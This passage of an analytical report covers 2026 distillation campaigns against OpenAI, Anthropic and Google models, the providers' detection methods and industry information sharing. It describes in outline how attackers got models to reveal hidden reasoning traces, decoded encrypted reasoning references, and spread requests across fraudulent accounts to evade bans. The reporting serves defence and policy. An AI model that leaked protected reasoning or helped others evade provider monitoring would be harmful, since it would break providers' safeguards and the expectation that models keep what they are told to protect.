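A ban also can't recover the answers a distiller has already collected. It only stops that account from collecting more, and even this may not last long. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes how Chinese companies automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Bans still make distillation slower and more expensive, especially if replacement accounts are hard to get. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had been closing suspicious accounts since the autumn of 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that distillation was continuing.

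### The July 2026 campaign

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI disclosed on 30 September 2026 a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The people behind it got the models to reproduce this protected reasoning in a form they could read.

OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July. It began at a low level and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fit the same extraction pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached about 15,000, and OpenAI said it had "fully disrupted" the operation. These figures come from *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). Despite that headline, OpenAI said the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or get direct access to stored conversations.

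On the two busiest days, the users in the pattern sent an average of fewer than four requests each. No rule based on each user's request volume could have caught them, since someone planning a holiday might send more. OpenAI detected the campaign because thousands of users sent similar requests, a similarity it could see only by comparing accounts. This is good evidence that OpenAI was right to investigate groups. It also suggests that counting requests per account has become a poor way to find well-organized distillers.

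OpenAI told Congress in February that it trained its models not to reveal their reasoning traces, but five months later outsiders had found a way around its protections. OpenAI called the method novel, though outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August. OpenAI said other companies' models have the same weakness, and it shared what it had learned with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

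It is unclear how much the operators obtained. 日本時事新聞 points out that the 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI's count doesn't show how many succeeded. The count covers two days of a campaign that lasted about four weeks. No public evidence links the extracted reasoning to any particular student model.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. It said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related, so the accusation doesn't extend to all 15,000 users. Others can't confirm the attribution from the available evidence, because OpenAI published no technical evidence for it and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

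OpenAI's disclosure of the July campaign is better than its letter about DeepSeek in that it gives dates and totals. This shows that the company can publish such figures without ruining its defenses. In both cases, the public has only OpenAI's word for who was responsible. The company repeated both accusations in its November post.

### The repairs and their costs

OpenAI banned the accounts involved in the July campaign and fixed the bug that had exposed the reasoning. It also tightened its signup and infrastructure controls and expanded its monitoring of network traffic. Stricter signup controls make it harder to replace banned accounts with new ones.

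The November test results suggest that OpenAI's defenses were still far from complete at the end of the summer. OpenAI had six AI models play the attacker, giving them only the information an outside user would have and letting them change tactics in response to what they saw. It had released GPT-6 Astra in September, more than a month after shutting down the July campaign. Against the defenses the model had at release, attacks aimed at its hidden reasoning about earlier questions extracted some of that reasoning 54.0% of the time on average. Attacks on its reasoning about the current question succeeded 22.9% of the time.

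For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, the two rates were 0.2% and 0.9%. If each of 16,000 requests were a separate attack, a success rate of 54.0% would yield 8,640 traces and a rate of 0.2% would yield 32. Both the model and its defenses differ between the two cases, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. OpenAI also designed and ran the test and chose the attackers. A new method could do better, as the one in July did. OpenAI has started to apply some of the improved defenses to GPT-6 Astra as well.

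Anthropic reported similar progress a month earlier, estimating from early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

OpenAI's fixes also affect ordinary developers. With the new models, the API ties protected reasoning to the conversation it came from and discards it if an earlier part of that conversation changes. Many legitimate programs make such changes to save space. For example, an AI agent that works on a task for hours may replace old messages with a summary or shorten a long tool result. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which uses more tokens, costs more and takes longer, and the answer may be worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the end of a conversation without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations that preserves the reasoning that follows.

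In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a post on a personal blog, O'Shei (2026) objects to any hiding of reasoning traces. O'Shei argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an AI agent is doing. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes a database.

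The objection is serious for companies that give agents real power over their systems. Summaries help somewhat, but a summary could leave out the sentence in which the agent decided to ignore an instruction. OpenAI can still read the full traces, so its customers depend on it to notice problems in their own systems. Whether the secrecy is worth this depends on how much it slows distillers down, and OpenAI's experiment with the two students is evidence of only a moderate slowdown.

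### "Ecosystem security" and what OpenAI wants from the government

In the letter, OpenAI argued for "ecosystem security", which means protecting the whole chain of companies through which people reach US models, as well as each model. A distiller that meets strong defenses at one company can go to another whose model is nearly as good. Suppose a distiller splits its requests evenly among three US companies, and one of them blocks them all. If the other two do nothing, the distiller can collect as much as before by sending each of them 50% more requests.

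The US agencies' description of Chinese companies supports this argument. They said these companies spread their operations across providers, platforms and routes to avoid detection at any single point. They also said some third-party aggregators, a kind of router, automatically obscure information about their users.

OpenAI asked the government to help with four things it can't see or control by itself: routers, shared intelligence, cloud services and payments.

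If the law required router operators to check customers and keep records, investigators would have the identities that are missing from OpenAI's logs. The requirement would work best on established American businesses. A reseller that operates from outside the United States using fraudulent accounts already breaks the rules and would probably ignore this requirement.

Intelligence agencies may have information about a front company's owners that traffic analysis could not reveal. Such information could have helped OpenAI decide whether an account belonged to a DeepSeek employee or to an unrelated programmer in Hangzhou. The public might gain little, though, because an attribution based on secret intelligence is even harder to check than one based on a company's private logs.

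Restrictions on cloud services could affect distillation both when resellers rent servers to pass on requests and when a distiller trains the student model, which takes a great deal of computing power. Payment controls would act earlier, when someone opens an account. Valid payment cards in believable names are harder to obtain by the thousand than new email addresses, which are free. Both measures would also affect Chinese customers who have no interest in distillation.

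OpenAI requires operators of services that give others direct access to its models, such as routers, to get its review and approval. It published this change to its usage policies on 21 October 2026, and the requirement took effect on 20 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that an app doesn't need approval just because it builds a model into its own features. A travel app that uses GPT-6.2 to suggest itineraries is therefore exempt, but a service that lets its customers send any prompt to the model needs approval. 东方财富网's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports that approved partners must match OpenAI's safety standards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement with OpenAI.

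The new rule addresses the main problem with the routers in the DeepSeek accusation, since a partner that must investigate violations has to know something about its users. It also gives OpenAI power over businesses that make it easy for customers to switch to a cheaper rival. OpenAI could use that power only for security, but a router that sends many of its customers to Google or Anthropic has reason to worry about the approval process. A government rule that applied equally to every provider would carry less of that risk.

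OpenAI has also asked more of the government since February. In November it backed legislation that would let the United States identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities from American models, and it called for tighter export controls on chips. Sanctions would penalize a company even after it had collected the data, which none of OpenAI's own defenses can do. But the government would need to be confident about who was responsible, and so far OpenAI has not shared its evidence on that.

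Bans and router checks would not easily stop a developer from buying conversations that other people have already had with OpenAI's models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singles out this trade as harder to stop than direct attacks. The original requests may have come from customers with real questions, so OpenAI's logs might contain nothing unusual.

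## Anthropic's account of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its Claude models. Unlike OpenAI, it gave totals, reporting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. In September, Anthropic published a longer report covering seven companies and far more traffic.

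### What each company wanted from Claude

Anthropic says DeepSeek targeted Claude's reasoning across many kinds of task. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is a plausible reconstruction, not Claude's hidden reasoning trace, but a student model can still learn from it. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics for use in reinforcement learning. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "one point for the right total, one for the right units".

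Other DeepSeek prompts asked for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Few businesses outside China would need such material in bulk, so the prompts suggest a developer that has to comply with Chinese censorship, but they don't identify which one.

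DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic took this as a sign of "load balancing", which means spreading work over many accounts to get more done, keep running if one account fails, and avoid detection. A reseller's accounts could look the same whoever its customers were. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to DeepSeek by tracing request metadata to specific researchers at the company, but it didn't say what the metadata contained.

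Moonshot was mostly interested in agents, systems in which a model carries out a task by itself over many steps. It wanted examples of Claude reasoning through such tasks, using software tools, writing code, analyzing data and interpreting images, as well as material for agents that operate a computer. Later it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The strength of that evidence depends on which details matched. One matching name could be a coincidence, but matching names, employers and cities for several people would be hard to explain as coincidence.

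MiniMax concentrated on agents that write code and coordinate several tools. Anthropic identified it from metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and checked the timing of the requests against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, though a quick switch alone is weak evidence of distillation.

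Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions and said it was publishing the post "to make the evidence available" to everyone affected. But the post only describes the evidence, without including account records or the dates of the campaigns, so outsiders can judge whether Anthropic's claims are coherent but can't check them.

### Why a single account looks harmless

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. A programmer who sends Claude 30 prompts every working day would reach that in about a month. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 requests per account. The other two companies' accounts averaged fewer than 600.

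The prompts can look just as ordinary. Anthropic gave an example, similar to ones it had seen, that tells Claude it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. But Anthropic saw variations on such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Suppose 300 accounts send 30,000 versions of the analyst prompt in a month. Each account sends about three a day, so to a provider that checks accounts one at a time, they look like 300 people interested in data analysis. A provider that compares accounts might notice that 12 of them share a payment card, that those 12 start and stop within the same minute as 200 others, and that all of them use the same template. Each link could be innocent, but hundreds of unrelated customers are very unlikely to have all three in common.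 Requiring several kinds of link also reduces false alarms, which make up most of the results when a single test is used to find a rare activity.

If distillers use more accounts, each one looks less suspicious, but they need more cards, email addresses and network connections, and have more chances to reuse one.

Resellers make the links between accounts harder to interpret. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In such a network, a shared payment card may show only that two accounts belong to the same reseller. Anthropic later found that some of the accounts Alibaba used were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has to rely on the prompts and metadata to divide such traffic among the companies behind it, and could mistakenly attribute one company's requests to another.

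Even the content of a customer's requests may not show whether the use is legitimate. TechInformed reported that Erik Cambria, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, called the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry".

### Anthropic's four responses

The first response Anthropic described in its February post was better detection. It built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognize distillation in API traffic, including attempts to get Claude to write out its reasoning, and tools to find coordinated groups of accounts. By September, it was trying to identify the organization behind a group before acting, so that it could shut down the whole operation at once.

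Anthropic also began sharing technical indicators, such as signs of a particular network, with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Cloud providers matter because the reseller networks spread their requests over cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's API.

Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The stricter checks inconvenience students and small companies. Anthropic has since started asking some users to prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or of access from a country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail.

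Identity checks work less well against stolen API keys, because the legitimate companies that own the keys would pass the checks. Resellers often use such keys, according to Anthropic's September account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Bans can also be evaded. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. In a separate case involving biology researchers, Anthropic shut out a platform in May, but its operator was back within days.

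In February, Anthropic was still developing the fourth response, safeguards in its products and models. It wanted to make Claude's output less useful for distillation without making it worse for customers. Researchers have also pursued this aim by altering a model's answers. By September, Claude was summarizing its reasoning before it responded. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. OpenAI later did much the same.

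In a statement about Fable 5 that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in June, Anthropic indicated that users can see when it intervenes against a suspected distillation attempt. This visibility is fairer to researchers flagged by mistake, but it also lets distillers see which attempts failed. Anthropic described one company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

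### How much 150,000 exchanges could teach a model

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies and comes first in Anthropic's February post, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Within a day, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert responded in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 samples were "only scratching the surface" of a serious experiment and would have a negligible effect on its next model. He also suspected that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing.

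For Moonshot and MiniMax, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens of data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from examples of good answers. Lambert considered ten times that amount reasonable, so the two companies' exchanges could have meaningfully improved their models.

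The same assumption puts DeepSeek's total at 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, or 8 to 19% of the Olmo 3 set. The true figure could be well below this range, because a grade is usually much shorter than a programming session.

Later in the year, natolambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* put the size of fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts with high-quality answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be about 15% of such a set, before DeepSeek removed any duplicates or bad answers. Used as grades, they would cover fewer than 19,000 problems if a student model attempted each problem eight times. Lambert thought DeepSeek had probably used the grades for a small experiment or to get its own grading model started.

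Counting samples is a crude measure, as Interconnects acknowledges. A small amount of data from a strong teacher can help a lot in a field where the student is weak. But researchers have often found that a particular teacher's output makes a student worse, and sometimes a smaller model is the better teacher. Reinforcement learning also requires the student to produce its own attempts, which takes a lot of computing power, and text from Claude can't replace those attempts. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

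Anthropic disagrees about how much data a distiller needs. It says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns in its September report had collected. But those campaigns ranged from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, so it is unclear how many "fewer" means. Even the smallest campaign was more than twice the size of DeepSeek's in February.

Lambert's estimate is therefore the better guide to those 150,000 exchanges. It doesn't cover anything DeepSeek took from Claude without Anthropic noticing, or from other companies' models.

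### Seven companies in September

Anthropic's next major accusation was against Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models. In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). Uren (2026) dates the campaign to 22 April–5 June in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

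The accusation against Alibaba undercut one explanation of the February cases. The blog Interconnected had argued that independent Chinese developers distill because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups can use data from their sister companies' users. That explanation fits DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Alibaba, which is a large technology group.

The September report attributes campaigns to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies that month, including StepFun but not Xiaomi or SenseTime. Anthropic gave totals for five of its seven:

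| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

If the June letter was complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million of its total exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but the letter may also have left out earlier traffic that Anthropic found later.

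At that peak, Alibaba was using a little over 3,500 accounts, so each sent up to about 850 requests a day. These accounts were far more conspicuous than the average one in February, although a busy coding agent can also send hundreds of requests a day. All their requests also included the same instruction for Claude to write out its reasoning before answering.

In October, Anthropic estimated that it had cut what distillers collect by 90 to 99%. At Alibaba's scale, a 90% cut would still leave about 15 million exchanges in three months, nearly as many as all three companies in the February post combined. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million.

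DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was 80 times what Anthropic had reported in February. Lambert's judgment that the effect would be negligible can't be assumed to hold for this much data. But some of these exchanges were customers' requests that DeepSeek had passed on to Claude, and these may have been less useful for training than prompts DeepSeek had designed itself.

Anthropic says Moonshot did this too. It silently forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is fewer than six requests per account per day. Because real customers had written the requests, they wouldn't have the repeated templates that revealed the campaigns in February. A provider would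 have to rely much more on account and network records to detect them.

Some of the customer questions passed to Claude contained confidential information. DeepSeek passed on working login details for a Russian government database, and a Moonshot customer unknowingly sent Claude surveillance footage data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that a company that has Claude answer its customers depends on Claude to run its service, whereas distillation uses Claude's output to train a model. Some customers who were impressed by Kimi may therefore have been judging Claude's answers.

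Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also extracted Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference instead of its full reasoning, and the API can look up that reference later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, both companies saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session. OpenAI disclosed a comparable weakness in its own models that month, and linked the core of the July campaign against it to people working for Moonshot. The two accusations strengthen each other, though less than they would if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't share information about distillers.

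The September report also suggests how a provider can learn what happens on a customer's computers. SenseTime had Claude write the code for its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor its training runs, so Anthropic could see work it normally couldn't. OpenAI might have learned about DeepSeek's code in a similar way, but it hasn't said so.

Other parts of the report rest on inference. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company and that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. From this it concludes that MiniMax wanted to collect users' exchanges for training. The hidden ownership is suspicious, but the choice of models is weak evidence, because Chinese customers have little need for a reseller to use Chinese models.

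Anthropic names three versions of Qwen that it says Alibaba trained with Claude's reasoning, but it doesn't name a particular Kimi model, so its report doesn't settle the dispute over whether Moonshot distilled US models to build Kimi K3. In July, researchers said there was no good evidence that Moonshot had (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

None of the main companies offered an alternative account when the report came out. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours, according to 林. Alibaba did not immediately respond either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

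### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people responded to the February post by citing Anthropic's own training data. In September 2025, the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic also faced a case over scraping content from Reddit.

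Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Free Press Journal's *You've Stolen Data Too*. He also referred to "multi-billion dollar settlements", which overstates the $1.5 billion settlement. Sify added that the Chinese companies had at least paid for API access, although Anthropic later reported that resellers often used stolen cards and keys.

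Chinese critics make the related complaint that US companies condemn a technique they use themselves. China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusations groundless and a "clear double standard" (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). After the accusation against Alibaba, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, described Anthropic's strategy as kicking away the ladder (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

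Anthropic says distillation is legitimate but objects to how these companies did it. 林 reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models, and that unauthorized distillation lets competitors shorten their research and charge less.

This deals with the complaint about technique but not the one about training data. The authors also objected to how Anthropic had obtained their books, and the Reddit case concerns collecting text from someone else's service. If companies are to be judged on whether they obtained their material properly, Anthropic has to meet the same standard. In its favor, Anthropic paid the authors after they sued, while none of the Chinese companies is known to have paid Anthropic. But as of the day after its February post, Anthropic hadn't announced a lawsuit against any of them.

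A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), objects that Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" for breaking a contract, opening accounts by fraud, and secretly forwarding customers' requests, which are three different things. The commentator thinks Anthropic does this to get the United States to outlaw training on a model's output, which would otherwise be a matter for commercial dispute. The commentator also criticizes the Chinese companies' founders, calling them politically foolish for underestimating how a contract dispute could be turned into a national security issue.

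Using stolen cards and exposing customers' secrets would be wrong whatever Anthropic did with pirated books. The hypocrisy charge carries more weight against a ban on training with a model's output. US AI companies argue in court that their own use of other people's writing is fair use, and such a ban would give their models' text a protection that they say authors don't have.

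## Google's report and the sharing of warning signs between firms

Google published its own account of distillation on 12 February 2026, the day OpenAI sent its letter to Congress. Most of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concerns government-backed hackers who use Gemini, Google's family of models, to research targets or write phishing emails. In a shorter section, Google described a distillation campaign against Gemini's reasoning but did not say who was behind it. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing information about distillers.

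### The campaign against Gemini's reasoning

Gemini normally gives users a summary of its reasoning and withholds the full trace. In the campaign Google described, someone told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the main language of the user's input. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts and thought the variety of tasks suggested an attempt to replicate Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Written-out reasoning is harder to find in Korean or Thai than in English, so a developer would have a reason to extract it.

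Google said its systems recognized the attack in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack", protecting the internal reasoning traces. It didn't say how many traces the attackers obtained before that, or whether they kept Gemini's ordinary answers. An immediate block would probably have ended the campaign well short of 100,000 prompts, so Google may have let the requests continue while withholding the reasoning. Google also said some of its real-time defenses can make a student model perform worse, but it didn't say whether it used them here.

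CNAS estimated that 100,000 prompts would yield 1 to 2.5 billion tokens, using Lambert's assumption about the length of an exchange. That is 16 to 39% of the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. The real yield was probably smaller, because Google says it protected the full reasoning traces, which would have made up much of the text.

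Google generally attributed extraction attempts to researchers and private companies around the world. It named no company or country and declined to identify suspects, according to Android Authority. In the same report, Google did name hacking groups that had misused Gemini, including China's APT31 and Iran's APT42. It said it saw no direct attacks on leading AI models in 2025 by the government-linked groups it tracks. Chinese AI companies could still have been among the distillers, but Google offered no evidence that they were.

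Some later accounts don't maintain this distinction. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists Google with OpenAI and Anthropic as having revealed a pattern of Chinese distillation. CNAS acknowledges in one place that Google did not identify anyone, but says in another that all three companies attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities. Google's report is useful evidence that people attempt distillation on a large scale, but it doesn't corroborate OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek.

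The report is also Google's assessment of its own defenses. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) says it "frames the company as the victim and the hero". Google gave a number and part of a prompt, which is more than OpenAI gave Congress, but outsiders can't check its claim of success.

### The exchange through the Frontier Model Forum

On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that violated their terms of service. It cited anonymous sources. OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's reprint, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). Some sharing had begun earlier. In February,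 Anthropic said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

The Forum already had an agreement for such exchanges. In March 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out what its members could share:

- vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, including information about who is trying to gain unauthorized access to a model
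- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Distillation isn't on the list, but the list covers much of what a provider would want to share about it. A prompt that makes a model reveal its hidden reasoning is a vulnerability, and a network of fraudulent accounts is a threat. A customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a competing model on the answers fits less well, because the provider authorized the access and objects only to how the customer uses the answers.

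Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards by February 2026, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. That update didn't mention distillation. The forum published a brief on distillation a week later, on the day Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models.

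The brief catalogs methods without naming any company or country. One method uses a third model, called a discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The developer then trains the student until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Because nobody asks the teacher to grade answers, OpenAI's monitoring for ranking requests would not detect this method. The brief also lists the skills that distillers seek, such as scientific reasoning, programming and interpreting images. It contains no network addresses or account details that a provider could search for. Companies would have to exchange those privately.

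### What companies can learn by combining records

CNAS proposes that companies share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. An account indicator might be a payment card that a banned distiller used. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, but recovering an unknown text from its hash is impractical unless the text is very short. Two companies could therefore discover that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. The proposal borrows from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist content to help them remove it quickly.

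Distillers' prompts are harder to match than copies of a video. With an ordinary hash, changing one word produces a completely different hash, and Anthropic saw thousands of variations on a prompt. Companies could strip out the parts that vary before computing the hash, or use a method that gives similar texts similar hashes. However, a hash that preserves more of the similarity also reveals more about what the customer wrote.

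Combining records can expose a campaign too small for any one company to notice. Suppose four providers each receive an average of 2,500 requests a day that fit a certain template, all from ordinary customers. If the requests arrive independently, the standard deviation of the daily count, a measure of how much it varies, is about 50 (the square root of 2,500). If a distiller then sends each provider 100 extra requests a day, each provider's count rises by two standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one day in 44, so a provider watching 10,000 such templates would get about 230 false alarms a day.

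Together, the four providers expect 10,000 requests, with a standard deviation of 100. The distiller adds 400, a rise of four standard deviations. Chance would produce that only about once in 32,000 days, so watching 10,000 templates would lead to one false alarm every three days. In general, the size of the rise in standard deviations is

z = √n × d / √m

where n is the number of providers, m is the usual daily count at each, and d is the number of extra requests that each receives. Real traffic is less orderly. It can rise at all four providers at once, for example when a school term begins, and the benefit of combining records is then smaller.

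Shared records could also help with attribution, the weakest part of OpenAI's public case against DeepSeek. For example, OpenAI might know which card paid for a suspicious account, and Google might have seen the same card on an account that once connected from an AI developer's office. Neither company alone could identify the developer behind the suspicious account. The closest public example is Anthropic's statement that industry partners confirmed some of its attributions, but it didn't say which ones. The companies' published accounts don't describe any campaign that they found only by pooling records.

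Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a customer and OpenAI bans the customer because of the warning, the two companies appear to agree, but only Anthropic has assessed the customer. An insurer that runs the same overnight job with several providers could look suspicious to all of them and lose access to every leading US model at once. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing the underlying evidence and investigating it separately.

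### Competition law, privacy and trade secrets

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals. If OpenAI tells Google that a distiller used a certain payment card, each company can still decide separately what to do. But if they agree that neither will serve the cardholder, or that both will show customers less of their models' reasoning, they are jointly limiting what people can buy.

In June, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that companies need clearer guidance on what security information they may share under competition and export control law, especially about distillation. In further testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole said that competition law had made members cautious even about discussing how to spot distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to stop it at all. The collaboration was therefore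 much narrower than headlines about companies uniting to combat copying implied.

US regulators addressed a similar fear about cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise competition concerns. Congress passed an exemption the next year. CNAS doubts that distillation fits neatly into these arrangements, because distillers abuse a commercial service and don't need malware or a break-in. Companies can ask regulators for an opinion on a specific plan, but according to Just Security this often takes months, and Alibaba moved its traffic to new accounts in far less time.

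A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would protect information sharing and joint action against distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address the risks the bill covers. They could also agree to delay releasing a model if they notified the Justice Department first. A joint delay restricts competition much more than a shared list of suspicious accounts, because customers would have to wait for a better product. The Just Security article supports the bill. The people who wrote it had developed an earlier proposal through an institute that advised the bill's sponsors.

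Privacy law is a separate problem, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what US providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. One exception allows disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property. OpenAI could rely on this when it investigates someone copying its models, but a warning to Google would mostly protect Google, so the exception may not cover it. CNAS says it is unsettled how the law applies to industry-wide sharing, and wants regulators to confirm that companies may exchange hashes and account indicators. CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users, although a company often can't tell who is legitimate until it has investigated.

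Contracts can restrict what firms share more than the law does. Amazon belongs to the Forum, but its membership doesn't let Anthropic see the requests that reach Claude through Amazon, because Amazon has promised its cloud customers privacy.

The members also have trade secrets to protect from each other. A prompt that extracts Claude's reasoning would help OpenAI test its own defenses, but it would also show a competitor how to copy Claude. Details of a classifier could reveal how a company's customers use its products. The Forum says its procedures protect intellectual property, but it hasn't explained in detail how they do so. Toner recommended sharing threat intelligence because it also helps against other kinds of misuse, but warned the Senate that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks from governments and the public.

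Even unrestricted sharing among the Forum's members would leave gaps. As of August, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any start-up, which matters if, as OpenAI argues, distillers move to the least protected provider. CNAS wants the Forum to admit xAI and to include routers such as OpenRouter in its work on distillation. Routers know which customer sent each request, and they have a reason to cooperate because their business depends on access to US models. The US agencies' September advisory also recommended sharing with infrastructure partners, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

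### The Chinese criticism of the Forum

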